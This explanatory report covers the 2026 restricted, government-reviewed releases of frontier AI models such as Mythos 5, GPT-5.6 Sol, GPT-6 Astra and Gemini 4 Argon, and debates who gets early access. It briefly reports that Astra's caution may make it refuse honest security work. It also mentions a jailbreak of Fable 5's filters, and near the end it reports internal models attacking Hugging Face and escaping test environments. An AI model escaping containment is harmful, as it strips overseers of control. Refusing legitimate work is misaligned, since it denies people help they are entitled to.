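The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because the government knew which organisations would use it. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

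Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government computing power for testing and earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to find. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

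### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

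The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described the role in milder terms, saying it shared names and the government gave feedback. They also report that the government had approved the customers who got access first.

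OpenAI called its participation voluntary, though it was less free to refuse than that implies, because the government had forced its main rival's best models offline two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders who need them. OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to release the model widely within weeks. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* notes that the company might also benefit, because it would be harder to blame for later harm if the government had been involved in the release.

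Sol was about as good as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

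OpenAI released the three models to the public on July 9, after 13 days. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Smillie (2026) reports that Altman described a cooperative exchange with senior officials but did not say what had changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review uncovered a serious danger, led to minor adjustments or mainly caused a delay.

### Restricted releases by OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's pause

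OpenAI had restricted specialised security models before GPT-5.6. It had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security teams, and in April it announced the same approach for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) described GPT-5.5-Cyber as a response to Mythos Preview. In July, Google also restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and repairing software flaws. Quartz (2026) quoted Google's security staff as saying that restricting the model would give defenders a "head start".

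| Model or feature | Restricted access began | First users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | More than 50 organisations | Fable 5, a newer model with filters, on June 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | About 20 approved partners | Public release on July 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 21 | Governments and trusted partners | No date at launch |
| Full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra | Announced September 1 | Unnamed "alpha testers" | Planned once OpenAI was confident in its safeguards |
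| Gemini 4 Argon | End of September | Vetted cybersecurity experts | Subscribers, developers and businesses on October 13 |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model at OpenAI's Critical level that the company planned to release. Under the right conditions, it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human supervision. In an internal test with 20 serious vulnerabilities, it found two zero-days that were not part of the test and used them in its attack. OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but reserve its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

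In one test of inappropriate hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 percent and Sol refused 59 percent. The share that succeeded therefore fell by almost four fifths, from 41 to 8.5 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that the same caution could lead Astra to refuse honest security work. This test cannot measure how often that happens, because it includes only inappropriate requests.

Google at first restricted access to the whole Gemini 4 Argon model. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, its chief AI architect, wrote that safely releasing abilities like Argon's "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. About two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

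Anthropic, by contrast, paused the general release of new frontier models in the autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on November 30. The company's classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, according to an essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The June arrangement, with one model in two forms, depends on such classifiers. If they are not good enough, the developer has to choose between releasing a dangerous ability and withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

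### Unequal access and the case for a head start

Restricting access gives some organisations an advantage over others. The security software companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview, while smaller competitors outside the programme could not. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Attackers may prefer a small bank or a rural hospital with outdated software, and these organisations are less likely to have a security team that a developer would think of inviting.

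The programmes partly address this. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside Glasswing. The executive order told federal officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and put Mythos 5 into its security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But a hospital's own network may have faults that no supplier's update will fix, so the hospital could still need direct access.

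Choosing users also invites favouritism. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* pointed out that Google did not publish its selection criteria for Flash Cyber. OpenAI would not name Astra's testers. This secrecy may be good for security, because a public list would show criminals which companies' accounts to steal. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer has chosen the organisations that most need protection or its best customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue.

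When the government chooses who gets a model, a company that criticises the administration might wait longer than a friendly competitor. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company that lost out would have no legal remedy. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The published accounts don't establish that officials approved or rejected any GPT-5.6 customer for political reasons, but nobody outside the process could have found out if they had.

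A 2021 proposal called for a neutral board to choose the early users in a staged release. The board could publish its criteria, hear appeals and reserve places for organisations that are neither good customers nor politically connected. It could also choose users whose experience would be informative, such as a small foreign hospital or a school. It would need enough technical knowledge to judge a model's dangers, and enough independence to resist both the developer and the government. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, which would leave a board little time for appeals unless it had approved a pool of users in advance.

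Competitors limit how long any restriction can delay attackers. Within 80 days, OpenAI had a model about as good as Mythos Preview on one hacking test, though it kept that model on its own servers behind filters. A comparable open model is more useful to attackers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks, became available for download about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

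Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find 1,000 flaws, and they repair five a day. After 150 days they have repaired 750. An attacker who then gets an equally good model can exploit 250 flaws on a computer with every update installed, but all 1,000 on one with no updates. The head start therefore mostly protects people who keep their software up to date. Defenders could protect more people by repairing flaws faster or making updates automatic. A longer restriction would help only until a rival released something similar.

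Restriction also reduces the number of strangers who can misuse the model during the repairs. If 50 organisations have access, the developer can call each of them about a suspicious pattern, which it cannot do with hundreds of millions of people. This is a strong argument for a delay of weeks or months. However, it is hard to judge how much harm the delay prevented, since attacks could also fall because of better defences or rise because of other companies' models.

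### Learning from vetted users

Restricted release is better at preventing harm than at revealing how the public will use a model. The first people to get access are adults at work, with a defined task and a contract. They know that a language model can be wrong, and many of them can check its answers by running a program.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card called tests of ordinary conversation, including those on users' well-being and political bias, "less relevant" because so few people would have the model. Anthropic ran them anyway and put the results in an appendix. The tests became much more relevant nine weeks later, when it released Fable 5 to the public. By then, Anthropic could have learned a great deal from Glasswing about repairing browsers, but very little about how a lonely teenager would respond to the model.

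More users of the same kind would not solve this. Ten thousand security engineers may include as many people in suicidal distress as 10,000 ordinary ChatGPT users, but the engineers are unlikely to confide in a tool their employer gave them to examine server code. Even a year of observing them could teach a developer almost nothing about such conversations.

OpenAI designed its GPT-5.6 preview partly to learn whether the new filters would let people finish normal work, and asked partners to report unnecessary refusals and delays. Vetted professionals are good testers for this because they make many requests that resemble attacks and can explain afterwards why those requests were harmless. But the preview ran only through the API and the coding agent Codex, not in ChatGPT, where most messages have nothing to do with paid work.

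The first and later users of Gemini 4 Argon differed even more. Cybersecurity experts had it first, for about two weeks. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google then offered it to subscribers in the Gemini app and in Search, promoting better writing and more direct answers. Gemini was also gaining connections to more than 40 other apps to manage people's tasks. Security experts who had used Argon to try to break into servers would have had little reason to try it on everyday tasks such as organising a family's appointments.

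The early groups were more informative about attacks on safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found the way around Fable 5's filters. Someone with the same skills and worse intentions could have found it too, so experts are a reasonable stand-in for skilled attackers. They are a poorer stand-in for the many people who share tricks online without understanding why they work, because a crowd may stumble on a method that no expert would think to try.

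Limiting a model to approved users does not prevent harm it causes before its developer gives outsiders access. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models inside OpenAI, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later. The company then paused training new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test systems more thoroughly. CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments that summer. By November, Anthropic had delayed company-wide access to one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.
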